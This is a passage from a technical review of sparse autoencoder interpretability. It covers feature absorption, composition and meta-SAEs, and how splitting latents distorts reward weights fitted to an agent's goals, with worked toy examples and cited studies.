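The smallest example has two features with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one. Feature 2, say "is the word short", occurs only together with feature 1, "starts with S". The activation is $f_1$ with probability $p_{10}$, $f_1 + f_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, and zero otherwise. In the proof mentioned earlier, Chanin and colleagues use an SAE with two latents and no biases. Its encoder directions $u_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$ depend on the fraction $\delta$ of the parent direction that the child's decoder takes over:

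$$u_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad u_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

When only feature 1 is present, latent 1 has activity 1, latent 2 is off, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. When both features are present, latent 1 has activity $1-\delta$ and latent 2 has activity 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the expected total activity is $p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$, which falls as $\delta$ grows. At $\delta = 0$ the code is faithful, with one latent per feature. At $\delta = 1$ the child latent has fully absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent latent is silent whenever the child is present. With $p_{10} = 0.2$ and $p_{11} = 0.1$, the number of active latents works out as follows:

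| Features present | Probability | Active latents, faithful code | Active latents, absorbing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | $p_{10} + 2p_{11} = 0.4$ | $p_{10} + p_{11} = 0.3$ |

When absorption is partial, both latents are still active on a joint input, so the count of active latents stays at 0.4. A limit on that count, as in a TopK SAE, therefore favors only complete absorption, while a penalty on total activity favors every step towards it.

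The calculation assumes perpendicular features of constant strength and a child that never appears without its parent. If the child's decoder direction must have length one, the absorbing code's total activity is $p_{10} + \sqrt{2}\,p_{11} = 0.34$, still less than the faithful code's 0.4. Shi and colleagues add that the proof compares only codes in this family, so it doesn't establish that absorption occurs at a global optimum of the training objective.

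In this toy example, the absorbing code is globally optimal if decoder directions have length one and there is no decoder bias. Under these conditions, the total activity can't be less than the length of the reconstruction. A latent that points exactly along an activation reaches this minimum, and no other code can achieve a lower loss on that input. The two nonzero activations here are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, and the absorbing code has a latent along each. The argument doesn't carry over directly to real activations, which point in far more directions than a dictionary has latents.

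Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a more general result by idealising the SAE so that every input receives its best possible code. At an optimum of this problem, even a local one, no latent turns on only while another is active. A faithful child latent would turn on only while its parent is active, so the faithful code is not an optimum. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also proves that hierarchies of concepts produce absorbing patterns at partial minima, where changing either the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't lower the loss. These results suggest that we should expect the training objective to produce absorption whenever concepts form a hierarchy. Dorrell therefore warns against taking absorption as a sign that the network itself has no hierarchy.

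Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations built from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child.

When the parent's strength varied instead of staying constant, the parent latent still fired on joint inputs, but with an activity of about 0.22 rather than 1, and it did not fire when the parent was weak. A single latent for "parent plus child" can reproduce only one ratio of the two, and the parent latent makes up the difference. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the child occurred alone 5% of the time, though the parent latent's activity then fell only to 0.67.

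Sparsity can also favour broad latents if several children tend to occur together. *HiPACE* (2026) studies this case and, confusingly, uses "absorption" for a parent direction that takes over from its children. Suppose $k$ children are present, each adding its own component of length $\alpha$. One shared latent is sparser than $k$ separate ones but loses those components. The shared latent gives a lower total loss once the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, which is 0.5 for two children with $\alpha = 0.5$. An SAE may therefore be more likely to keep a general gem latent if the agent usually sees several colours of gem together.

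### How often absorption occurs

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first use k-sparse probes to find a letter's main latents, including any clean splits. They then collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents activate, sampling 200 at random if there are more. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 on the logit measure. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

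They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with activity penalties and others with TopK limits. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 0.35, or roughly a third of the words the probe recognises. The rate rose as L0 fell and was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000.

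A later comparison of seven SAE designs in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, is consistent with this. According to Shi and colleagues, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that nested portions of the dictionary work on their own. In most designs, then, training a larger dictionary doesn't remove a broad latent's exceptions and probably adds more.

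These rates are probably underestimates for the spelling task, because the method ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. But Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the method counts a word wrongly, and that it depends on three thresholds set by hand. Chanin and colleagues expect a required lead of 0.5 to 3.0 to work about as well as 1.0. The method also fails from around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it will answer.

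Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing ablation with a calculation of how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this approach. It counts a case as full absorption when the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. It also scores partial absorption and covers families of concepts as well as first letters. The calculation can work at any layer, but unlike ablation, it doesn't directly show that the model uses the absorbed component.

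If the training objective causes absorption, changing the objective should reduce it. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this by adding a penalty that compares activity across inputs. They pair each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, add the two root-mean-square activities over a batch, and multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions. In the example above, the unweighted sum is $\sqrt{0.3} + \sqrt{0.1} = 0.86$ for the faithful code and $\sqrt{0.2} + \sqrt{0.2} = 0.89$ for the absorbing code with decoder directions of length one. The faithful code is now preferred, although the preference would switch back if the child were common enough. In SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, the penalty lowered absorption without harming reconstruction.

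### Whether absorption is an error

All these scores count a disagreement between the probe and the SAE as the SAE's mistake. But researchers choose the probe's category, and the network may not use it. The network might store "short" as a single item that includes its spelling, in which case a separate latent for "short" would describe the network accurately. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a network may itself merge correlated features. A dictionary that also merges them can describe the network accurately even if it differs from the researcher's list of features.

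For "short", the ablation results count against this defence. Removing the latent's S component eliminated its effect on the answer, so the network seems to read the first letter of "short" from roughly the same direction it uses for other S words. This is good evidence, but only about one latent in one dictionary. The absorption rate doesn't repeat the check for every word, because a latent needs only a large effect and a slight similarity to the probe to count. For some absorbed words, the network could therefore be using something specific to the word.

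The objection is stronger for goals than for spelling. "Starts with S" has a definite boundary, so a latent for it that doesn't fire on "short" plainly has an exception, but an agent may have no category that matches an investigator's idea of a gem. If a gem latent doesn't fire on red gems, the SAE may have absorbed them, or the agent may process them separately. A score based on the investigator's labels can't distinguish these explanations.

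*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also raises doubts about SAE benchmarks in general. It audits six of SAEBench's evaluations by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking their scores through training and, where possible, checking them on artificial data with known features. The two that test whether removing selected latents affects only the intended concept gave worse scores as SAEs trained for longer. Most of the others were too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs. In a comparison of four closely related designs, only 7 of 34 scores differed by clearly more than chance.

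The audit leaves out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality, so the score's reliability is untested. The finding that absorption rises with dictionary size is fairly credible, because it appears across many SAEs and designs and theory predicts it. Small differences in score between two SAEs are much less credible, especially as SAEBench evaluated each dictionary only once.

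### Nine latents for six concepts

Absorption requires a hierarchy, but an SAE can also merge independent concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The larger dictionary contains no new information, but sparsity favours it for the same reason it favoured a separate latent for each colour of gem.

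The number of latents needed for combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. If three sizes are added to three colors and three shapes, a dictionary needs 9 latents for the basic concepts and 27 for the combinations. Composition is therefore practical mainly in large dictionaries, and it probably accounts for some of the latents that, in SAE stitching, resembled several latents from a smaller SAE. It can also leave an investigator without a latent that matches an agent's goal. If an agent pursued anything blue, the dictionary would have latents for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", but none for "blue".

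A smaller dictionary does not reliably prevent merging. Shi and colleagues describe "hedging", in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features because doing so reduces its reconstruction error. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, and a very low L0 can also mix correlated features. An investigator may therefore find merged concepts in both small and large dictionaries, for different reasons.

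Jin and colleagues estimate composition by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaging over the dictionary. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the result is 0 for the six basic latents and 0.5 for the nine combinations, because "blue square" and "blue circle" share the blue direction, which accounts for half of each one's squared length. Their penalty lowers this score in real SAEs. But related concepts may have similar directions in the network itself, so a lower score doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct features.

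### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

Leask and colleagues looked for composition in a language model by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. A meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE. It used about four meta-latents per direction on average and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

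The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which has meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into several sporting concepts, words starting with R and references to Ireland. A latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

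A language model wrote the descriptions, and Leask and colleagues tested them on 1,000 randomly chosen latents. They gave the model descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted best. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The test could be circular, because the descriptions of meta-latents come from the latents that use them, but each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents on average, so no single latent should dominate its description. A bigger weakness is that the four wrong options were random, so the model could often succeed by recognising a broad topic, even if the decomposition was imprecise.

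The meta-SAE also leaves 44.53% of the variance unexplained, which limits what the decomposition shows. The parts listed for Einstein would fit Manfred Eigen, a Nobel-winning German chemist, fairly well, so much of what makes the latent specific to Einstein may lie in the part that the meta-SAE leaves out. In the gem example, each specialised gem direction is half "gem" and half its own colour by squared length, so a meta-SAE with just a "gem" meta-latent would recover half of each. Similarly, we might see about 55% of the variance explained if a typical latent combined shared concepts with an equally large component of its own. That would be enough to show that latents overlap heavily, but not that they are only combinations of shared concepts.

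Some of the loss was inevitable, because the meta-SAE has only one meta-latent for every 21 latents and can't give each person or product its own. A larger meta-SAE would explain more, but one with a meta-latent for every latent could explain everything without decomposing any of them. The investigator again has to choose a dictionary size, and the choice affects which latents look atomic.

Some evidence suggests that the meta-latents aren't arbitrary. Many closely match latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the fit got only slightly worse. Latents in a large SAE therefore share much of their content with combinations of latents from a smaller one. Shi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein"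 from these parts, because the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder directions and doesn't test activations or interventions.

The amount of shared content also depends on how researchers train the original SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explain 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of its largest BatchTopK SAE, compared with 42% for a Matryoshka SAE. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the main SAE and the meta-SAE together, penalising the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. This should make latents harder to decompose, but it doesn't by itself make them match the units the network uses.

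### Whether a canonical list exists

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Stitching showed that their smaller SAEs were incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that the latents of a larger SAE aren't atomic. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set, and they are unsure whether one exists at all. Their evidence comes from two language models and doesn't include the largest SAEs. Absorption also complicates this, because a latent can keep its apparent meaning across sizes while the inputs that activate it change.

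Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list may exist. They assume that a network's activations combine features from a fixed set, with at most $K$ present at once, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs in sufficiently varied proportions. They prove that, under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

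This theorem doesn't apply to the colour-shape example because the proportions there don't vary. If blueness and squareness changed in strength independently, a single "blue square" latent couldn't reproduce both, just as an absorbing latent couldn't when the parent's strength varied. Merging therefore depends heavily on how varied the activations are. An agent trained in a maze where gems always look the same gives an SAE many opportunities to merge concepts, and a more varied environment should give it fewer.

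Peng and colleagues also predict that larger SAEs keep the most common features of smaller ones, and that parents lost to splitting return as SAEs grow further. They tested SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. For hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Recovery of some parents fell and then rose again as the SAEs grew.

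These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that absorption worsens as dictionaries grow. The models and measurements differ, and the role of sparsity may differ too. The theory of Peng and colleagues allows each input as many active latents as it has features and does not reward using fewer. A penalty on total activity always rewards merging, and Dorrell shows that with enough latents, this penalty eventually gives each distinct direction in the data its own latent. Whether a larger dictionary approaches a stable list may therefore depend on how researchers set the sparsity.

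The evidence is strong against treating the latents of any one SAE as a unique, complete and atomic list of features. It is much weaker against the idea that the network itself has such a set of features, since absorption and composition can both occur even if it does. An agent may still represent gems as a single category when the SAE's dictionary has no general gem latent, or has one that doesn't activate on red gems.

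## What splitting does to fitted reward weights

An investigator can misread an agent's goal even when an SAE splits a latent cleanly. Suppose an agent values all gems equally, and a larger SAE replaces a single gem latent with one latent per colour, without exceptions or merged concepts. The fitted reward weights can still differ between colours, so the investigator may conclude that the agent cares less about some colours than others.

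### A hundred gems

This example uses invented numbers. An agent meets 100 gems, 70 red, 25 blue and 5 green, and each is worth exactly 1 to it. For simplicity, the investigator observes the reward of each encounter and doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. A small SAE has a gem latent with an activity of 1 on every gem. A larger SAE has a latent for each colour, with an activity of 1 on gems of that colour and 0 on everything else. The split is exact:

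$$z_{\text{gem}} = z_{\text{red}} + z_{\text{blue}} + z_{\text{green}} .$$

Giving the gem latent a weight of $w$ therefore produces the same reward function as giving each colour latent a weight of $w$. *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions* (Yan and Bien, 2018) uses the same fact in reverse, merging features by forcing their weights to be equal. The larger dictionary can express every reward that the smaller one can, plus others, such as a reward for red gems only.

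This fails if the colour latents overlap or don't cover every gem. A gem that is half red and half blue might activate two colour latents, and equal weights would count it twice. A colourless gem might activate the gem latent but none of the colour latents, so no choice of colour weights could give it a reward.

With an exact split, ordinary least squares gives every latent a weight of 1 in both dictionaries. But a fit over thousands of latents easily follows noise, so investigators often add a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression penalises the square of each weight, and the lasso, or L1 regression, penalises its absolute value. The colour latents never fire together, so each weight has its own small problem to solve. For a latent that is active on $n$ gems, with a penalty of strength $k$, the solutions are

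$$\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-w)^2 + k w^2 \;\Rightarrow\; w=\frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad \min_w \tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-w)^2 + k|w| \;\Rightarrow\; w=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{k}{n}\Big).$$

*Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) gives the general form of the ridge result. Ridge multiplies each least-squares coefficient by $d^2/(d^2+k)$, where $d^2$ is the feature's sum of squares over the data, here simply $n$. The penalty $k$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance that the investigator expects among the weights. With $k = 5$, the fits are:

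| Latent | Gems | Least squares | Ridge | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Red gem | 70 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Blue gem | 25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Green gem | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

An investigator using the small dictionary would report that the agent wants gems, while one using the larger dictionary with an L1 penalty would report that it wants red and blue gems and is indifferent to green ones. The agent appears indifferent to green gems only because the larger dictionary splits gems by color.

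Further splitting makes this worse. If 20 latents cover five gems each, ridge gives all of them a weight of 0.50 and L1 gives all of them zero. Under L1, an agent that wants every gem it sees would appear to want none. An SAE that divided a circle of hues into dozens of narrow arcs could produce this result.

The exact numbers depend on how the L1 problem is written and how the latents are scaled, but green gems still come last under either convention below. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) leaves out the factor of one half in the L1 problem, so the same penalty removes half as much and green gems keep a weight of 0.50. In the earlier example with unit-length decoder directions, the specialised latents had an activity of $\sqrt{2}$. At that scale, the predicted reward for a green gem would be 0.67 with ridge and 0.29 with L1.

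Much the same happens if the investigator sees only the agent's choices. Suppose the agent chooses between each gem and an empty cell, and always takes the gem. A Bradley–Terry model with an L1 penalty of 5 gives a 0.95 probability of taking a gem if it uses the gem latent. If it uses the colour latents, the probabilities are 0.93 for red, 0.80 for blue and 0.50 for green, even though the agent took every green gem. The green weight would stay at zero until the agent had made more than ten choices between a green gem and an empty cell.

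### Why the rare colour loses its weight

Penalties can be interpreted as prior beliefs. *On the geometry of Bayesian inference* (2017) notes that ridge corresponds to drawing each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and the lasso to drawing it from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero. The independence causes a problem here because it treats the agent's attitudes to red and green gems as unrelated. The 95 rewarding encounters with red and blue gems therefore don't affect the estimate for green ones, which rests on five encounters and an initial guess of zero.

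The small dictionary builds in the opposite assumption, that colour makes no difference. We can also work out the ridge fit for priors in between, by letting the colour weights have the same prior variance as before but a correlation $\rho$ with each other:

| Prior correlation $\rho$ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
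| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The first row is the ordinary fit over colours, and the last is the fit over the single gem latent. When a larger dictionary splits the gem latent, the investigator moves from the last row to the first, probably without considering whether the agent's attitudes to different colours are related. A dictionary that kept a gem latent alongside the colour latents would fall somewhere between these two rows.

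Independence is a reasonable assumption for some agents, but results from decision trees suggest that it is often a poor default. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and makes one prediction for each leaf. In *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022) show that ridge regression on leaf membership shrinks each leaf's prediction by the factor in the gem example. They also fit the same tree using features for its branching points. Both sets of features can express exactly the same predictions, but with the branching features, ridge pulls each leaf's prediction towards those of the larger groups that contain it. This predicted better on all the real datasets they compared. However, the tree-building algorithm had chosen those groups to suit the outcome. An SAE groups activations without regard to reward, so its families of latents may be less helpful.

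A better penalty reduces the difference between the fitted weights but doesn't eliminate it. Agarwal and colleagues' formula gives the ideal ridge penalty $k$ for a single weight as the noise variance divided by the square of the true weight. If the observed rewards had a noise variance of 1, the ideal $k$ would be 1 for every latent in the gem example, and the average fitted weight would be 0.99 for the gem latent and 0.83 for the green one.

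Without the penalty, the green weight is unbiased but noisy. Its standard error is 0.45, and it misses the true value by more than 0.5 about one time in four. Yan and Bien prove that if a feature occurs only a fixed number of times, its least-squares weight never converges to the true value, however much other data the investigator collects. A more accurate green weight therefore requires more green gems.

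Ten times as many gems of every colour would raise the green weight to 0.91 with ridge and 0.90 with L1, if $k$ stays at 5. But lasso formulas often average the squared error over all observations, as Yan and Bien's does. A fixed penalty setting then removes every latent below a certain frequency, no matter how large the dataset is. In the gem example, a setting of 0.05 gives zero weight to any colour that makes up 5% or less of the gems. An investigator who chooses the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data will usually lower it as the dataset grows, which should give the rare colours nonzero weights again.

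### Rare words in hotel reviews

Yan and Bien found this pattern when they predicted TripAdvisor hotel ratings from the adjectives in each review. In a fit to 1,700 reviews, the lasso gave negative weights to "heard" and "loud", which appeared in 3.0% and 2.4% of reviews. It gave zero weight to six rarer words from the same family: "yelled", "shouted", "screaming", "crying", "blaring" and "banging". Four of these appeared in only one review each. Taken literally, these weights would mean that blaring noise doesn't bother reviewers, even though loud noise does.

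Their own method uses a tree of word similarities, built from other text, and lets neighbouring words in the tree share a weight. It gave "heard" and "loud" a weight of −0.128 and the six rarer words a weight of −0.039. Yan and Bien conclude that the lasso left those words out because they were rare, not because they were irrelevant. They argue this partly from their own experience of hotels, but the relevance of "blaring" is hard to dispute. The rarest adjective that the lasso selected was "filthy", which appeared in 0.47% of reviews, while their method gave weights to 797 adjectives that each appeared in a single review.

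The accuracy of these borrowed weights depends on the tree. In simulations, the method's predictions got worse as Yan and Bien distorted the tree, because unrelated features then shared weights. An SAE's decoder directions might provide a similar tree, since the specialised gem latents share the gem direction. But the agent may not value two things equally just because their latents have similar directions.

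Leaving out rare features beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. With all 169,987 training reviews, the lasso had a mean squared error of 0.731 using every adjective, and 0.765 using only adjectives that appeared in at least 0.5% of reviews. Together, the rare words carried useful information, even though there was little evidence about each one.

Yan and Bien also prove a result for an extreme kind of splitting in which every feature occurs exactly once, as if each gem had its own latent. Features in the same group have equal true weights, and one group's weights are all zero. For true weights within a certain range of sizes, the lasso's chance of finding which weights are nonzero, with the right signs, is at most about 37% in the limit of large data, whatever the penalty. Adding up the features in each correct group first makes the chance approach 100%. *Tree-Guided Rare Feature Selection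 and Logic Aggregation with Electronic Health Records Data* (2022) analyses a related method and finds that the potential gain over the lasso is largest when all the narrow features can be merged into one, as they can for an agent that wants every gem equally.

### When a broad weight hides a narrow wish

Suppose instead that the agent wants only red gems, with a reward of 1 for each red gem and 0 for the others. The colour latents now describe its goal better. Ridge gives red a weight of 0.93 and the other two colours zero. The least-squares weight on the single gem latent is 0.70, the average reward over the 100 gems. That weight looks like a mild wish for gems of any colour, which the agent doesn't have.

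The weight of 0.70 is right on average in the original maze only because 70% of the gems there are red. In a maze with 10 red gems out of 100, it predicts a total reward of 70 when the agent gets 10. The mean squared error is 0.45, compared with 0.10 for predicting that gems are worth nothing. If the investigator refitted the reward in this maze, the weight would be 0.10, although neither the agent nor the dictionary had changed.

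Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) study this problem for linear regression in general in *Models as Approximations, Part I*. When someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover. The colour mix plays the same role here, because the reward depends on colour but the model does not. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) stresses that the effect requires both a wrong model and a change in where the data fall. If the agent valued all gems equally, the least-squares weight would be 1 in any maze.

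A wrong model also makes weights vary from sample to sample even when the rewards contain no noise, as Buja and colleagues point out. If each gem has a 70% chance of being red, the gem weight has a standard error of about 0.05 in a sample of 100 and about 0.14 in a sample of 10. The agent is perfectly consistent, and the variation comes only from which gems it happens to encounter.

The usual formulas can misestimate this uncertainty. Buja and colleagues fitted a regression to data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The standard formula gave the percentage of industrial use a t-value of 2.8, which most analysts would take as clear evidence of an effect. A formula that doesn't assume the model is correct gave 1.5. The same could happen to a reward weight that looks well established.

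Fitting to behaviour runs into the same difficulty. The agent always takes a red gem over a green one, but the gem latent is equally active for both, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula and the model gives each choice a probability of one half. Maximum-entropy IRL also relies on a guarantee, which Ziebart and colleagues took from Abbeel and Ng (2004), that matching feature counts earns the same reward, but this holds only if the true reward is linear in the features. A learner that matched the agent's count of 100 gems could collect 100 green ones and earn nothing by the agent's own standard. Bobu and colleagues similarly warn that if a robot's features can't represent what a person wants, the robot may misinterpret the person's guidance and behave in ways nobody intended.

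A larger sample with enough green gems corrects the colour weights of an agent that wants every gem, but the gem weight of a red-only agent stays at 0.70 however much data comes from the same maze. The gem weight's error is visible in individual predictions, though, which are too low for every red gem and too high for all the others. A green weight of zero based on five encounters is harder to question.

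### Exceptions the agent does not make

So far, every latent has fired on exactly the gems in its description. With absorption, a gem latent might fire on red and blue gems but not on green ones, because a green-gem latent fires on those instead. If the agent again wants all gems and the investigator fits a reward to the gem latent alone, ridge gives a weight of $95/(95+5) = 0.95$, which to two decimal places is the same weight that a latent firing on all gems would get. But the fitted reward function gives no reward for green gems.

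A reader would correctly conclude from the latent's description and weight alone that the agent wants gems. If they calculated the reward of each gem, though, they would wrongly conclude that it wants all gems except green ones. The exception comes from the SAE, and more data can't remove it from a fit that uses only the gem latent.

Adding the green-gem latent lets the fit represent the correct reward again. But absorbing latents are often narrow and rarely active, so this one has the same problem as any rare child latent. With five green gems, its weight is 0.50 under ridge and zero under L1. An L1 fit can reproduce the false exception even though the dictionary contains the latents needed to avoid it.

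Partial absorption causes a milder version of this error. In an earlier toy example, the parent latent's activity fell to 0.22 when the child was present. At that level, a ridge regression on the gem latent alone would predict a reward of about 0.21 for a green gem. The agent would seem to care only a little about green gems, although it values them as much as any other gem.

Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses where a latent has to track a behaviour completely, such as bias or deception. A reward function with a large negative weight on a "deception" latent doesn't penalise deceptive answers on which that latent doesn't fire. They also expect that describing a model's behaviour may take many more latents than it seems. A reward for words starting with S, for example, would need a weight on the general S latent and on each latent that has absorbed an S word.

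Composition has a similar effect on wishes that cut across the dictionary's categories. Suppose an agent wants anything blue and meets ten blue squares, ten blue circles and ten blue triangles. A latent for "blue" would get a weight of 0.86 with ridge or 0.83 with L1. If the dictionary has only latents for combinations of colour and shape, each of the three blue ones gets 0.67 with ridge or 0.50 with L1. None of these combinations is especially rare, but the evidence for one wish is spread over three weights, and a blue star might activate none of the three latents.

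An investigator could notice that all the blue latents have similar weights and infer that the agent wants blue things. This is harder if some combinations are rarer than others, because shrinking each weight separately then makes equal values look unequal. It is harder still if the agent also likes squares, because the blue-square latent should then have the highest weight, which could look like a special preference for blue squares.

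### Predicting and describing

Checking predictions may not reveal these errors, because fits with different weights can predict almost equally well. Suppose the observed rewards for the agent that values every gem equally have a noise variance of 1. On new gems with the same mix of colours, the ridge fit over the gem latent has an expected squared error of 1.01, and the fit over the colour latents has 1.04. The errors differ by only about 3%, although the average weight on green gems is wrong by half, because only one gem in twenty is green. In a maze with only green gems, the errors would be 1.01 and 1.30.

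The gap is similar in size on the hotel data. With 1,700 reviews, the mean squared error was 0.894 for the lasso and 0.870 for Yan and Bien's method. With all the training reviews, the errors were 0.731 and 0.729. These scores alone give little indication that the two methods treated hundreds of words differently.

Researchers often judge rewards recovered for simulated robots by the behaviour they produce. Baimukashev and colleagues do this for the control tasks described earlier, because comparing two reward functions directly doesn't show how well an agent can do the task. On the pendulum swing-up task, they fitted rewards over hand-picked features, automatically selected features and the full list of candidates. Agents trained on these rewards scored −214, −217 and −221, which are too close to show which list best describes what the demonstrator was pursuing.

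In balancing a pole on a cart, however, the selected features gave a score of 455, while the full list, which included all of them, gave only 115. Any reward that can be built from the selected features can also be built from the full list, so the difference must come from the fitting. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or chance correlations caused it. This is direct evidence that a richer set of features can lead to a worse reward, though the extra features here were polynomials of the state, not split latents.

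Retraining the SAE could also change the description. Shi and colleagues discuss experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues on which latents reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start. The latents that don't reappear tend to fire rarely and have little effect individually, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in each run. Reward functions fitted over two such SAEs might therefore predict about equally well but place their smaller weights on different latents.

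When the true reward is known, comparing the fitted reward with it is a stronger test than comparing behaviour. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) recovered a reward for a simulated running robot from demonstrations. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.78 over 150 trajectories. They also changed one of its weights and trained new agents. Average forward speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17 when they changed the weight in one direction and fell to 0.09 when they changed it in the other, but speeds within each condition varied by more than these differences. This gives some support for reading that weight as a preference about speed.

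Individual weights can be far off even when the fitted reward correlates highly with the true reward over trajectories. Suppose the numbers of red, blue and green gems vary independently between trajectories, with variances in the ratio 70:25:5. The L1 reward over colours gives green gems no value, yet its correlation with the agent's true reward is 0.97.

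## Rewards and preferences that have been fitted over latents

Researchers have fitted real preferences over SAE latents several times, mostly using choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Their dictionaries range from 32 to more than 100,000 latents, so the results show fitted preferences at very different granularities. Only one of these studies reports results for several dictionary sizes, and it compares benchmark scores but not weights.

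### Thirty-two latents for human preferences

Movva and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets, including votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena and upvotes from Reddit. They used a commercial embedding model to turn each response into a vector with 1,536 coordinates, then trained a separate SAE for each dataset to reconstruct the difference between the vectors of the two responses in a pair. Each SAE had 32 latents, with about four active on a typical pair, and a nested loss also trained the first eight latents to reconstruct the difference on their own.

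Each of these latents is positive when the first response shows its property more, and negative when the second does. When Movva and colleagues used an ordinary ReLU, which doesn't allow negative values, the SAEs learned redundant pairs of latents, one for each direction. So feature splitting doesn't cause all of the duplication in a dictionary.

A logistic regression on the 32 latents predicts people's choices moderately well. Across five of the datasets, its AUC averages 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter language model. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The regression achieves 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

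Movva and colleagues chose the dictionary size based on how redundant the latents were and how many had descriptions that passed a statistical check. They give no figures for their claim that larger dictionaries hardly improved predictions, but their other results make it plausible. The SAE computes its latents from the embeddings, so a regression on all 1,536 coordinates gives a ceiling for a dictionary of any size, though only a rough one because the latents aren't a linear function of the embedding. That regression averages about 0.70, which leaves room for an improvement of only 0.03. There is more room on HH-RLHF, where the latents score 0.587 and the embedding 0.647.

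Thirty-two latents would be far too few for a language model's activations, which can represent almost anything a text might mention. But two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common, and subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of it. Movva and colleagues found that the remaining differences were few and specific.

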